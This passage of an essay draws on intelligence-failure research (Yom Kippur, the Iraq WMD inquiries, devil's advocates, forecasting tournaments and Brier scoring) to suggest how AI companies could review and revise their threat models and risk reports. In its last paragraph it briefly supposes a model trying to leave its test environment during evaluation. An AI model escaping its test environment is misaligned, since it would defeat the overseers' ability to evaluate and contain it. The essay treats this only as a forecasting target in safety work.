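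Nobody has shown that such a course improves AI threat models. It is cheap enough for a company to try with the people who write risk reports, and the company could train half of them first and compare the two groups' forecasts. Even if the course worked, it would correct only individuals' judgements. In 1973 most of Israel's specialists had already reached the right conclusion, and more training would not have put their view in front of the cabinet.

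### Devil's advocates and real disagreement

Both Iraq inquiries wanted agencies to challenge prevailing views more often. The British committee suggested using devil's advocates. The American commission wanted groups "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that they would be only part of a solution and that analysts also had to test alternatives in their everyday work.

Experiments suggest that sincere dissent helps groups more than a devil's advocate does. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more original solutions when someone sincerely held a minority view than when someone played devil's advocate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) gave groups of employees and managers a business decision to make. Real disagreement made the groups less likely to look mainly for information that supported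 their first choice. A devil's advocate also helped, but less.

Israel tried this remedy after 1973 by setting up a devil's advocate unit in military intelligence. Hamas's attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023 still came as a surprise. A formal right to object clearly doesn't guarantee that leaders will act on the objection. Still, one failure in fifty years doesn't prove the idea useless, since nobody can count the mistakes such a unit may have prevented.

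External review of a company's risk reports is closer to real disagreement than having an employee play devil's advocate. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reports in 2026, which an employee in that role would have found harder to do.

Reviewers need to see the evidence, however. In September 2002, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service received a report from an untested source that Iraq had sped up its production of chemical and biological weapons. To protect the source, the service did not show the report to the defence specialists best able to judge it. Their managers used the report to justify firm language in a government dossier, and the service withdrew the report as unreliable the following July. The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought the service should have found a way to let the specialists see it. A company that removes sensitive details from a risk report should therefore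 let at least some outside specialists read them.

Independent reviewers also need information from separate sources. *Case Study* describes how Western agencies shared reports on Iraq without naming the sources, so several agencies could seem to confirm a claim that had come from one person. Reviewers of AI risk could create the same false agreement if they came from the same few organisations that wrote the tests.

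### Predictions that can fail

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence on how to revise a forecast. Its volunteers predicted political and economic events in a four-year tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 of these predictions on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first estimate or to make rare, large changes.

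Much of this evidence is correlational, and good forecasters may update often because they follow the news more closely. But the organisers did assign training at random, and it improved accuracy, partly by leading people to make smaller changes. This seems to conflict with Heuer's warning that people absorb small pieces of news into an old view without noticing. Forecasters may have been less prone to this because they had to enter a new number, which makes it easier to notice when several small pieces of news point the same way.

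AI companies usually revise their threat models in large steps, months apart. Between revisions they could publish a probability for each important threat and update it every month. Some updates would still need to be large, for example when a new model completes tasks that every earlier one had failed.

Anyone can score such forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

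score = (p − o)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and one of 60% scores 0.36 if the event does not happen. A warning of "substantial risk" could mean either number, so nobody can score it. Mandel (2019) wants intelligence agencies to monitor their accuracy openly, and the argument applies equally to writers of AI risk reports.

Some researchers have started to make falsifiable predictions. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* set out nine about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI help might happen. The authors imagined the disaster first and worked back to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could lead to it. This makes their threat model unusually clear, but nobody can fully check the predictions until such an attack happens.

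People learn faster from predictions about nearer events. Forecasters who predicted the result of the laboratory trial of novices, for example, could soon check their numbers against it. A company could ask its staff to predict the results of every major test before running it, including whether a model will try to leave the test environment. Within a year, it would know which of its specialists' assumptions had led to the most accurate predictions.
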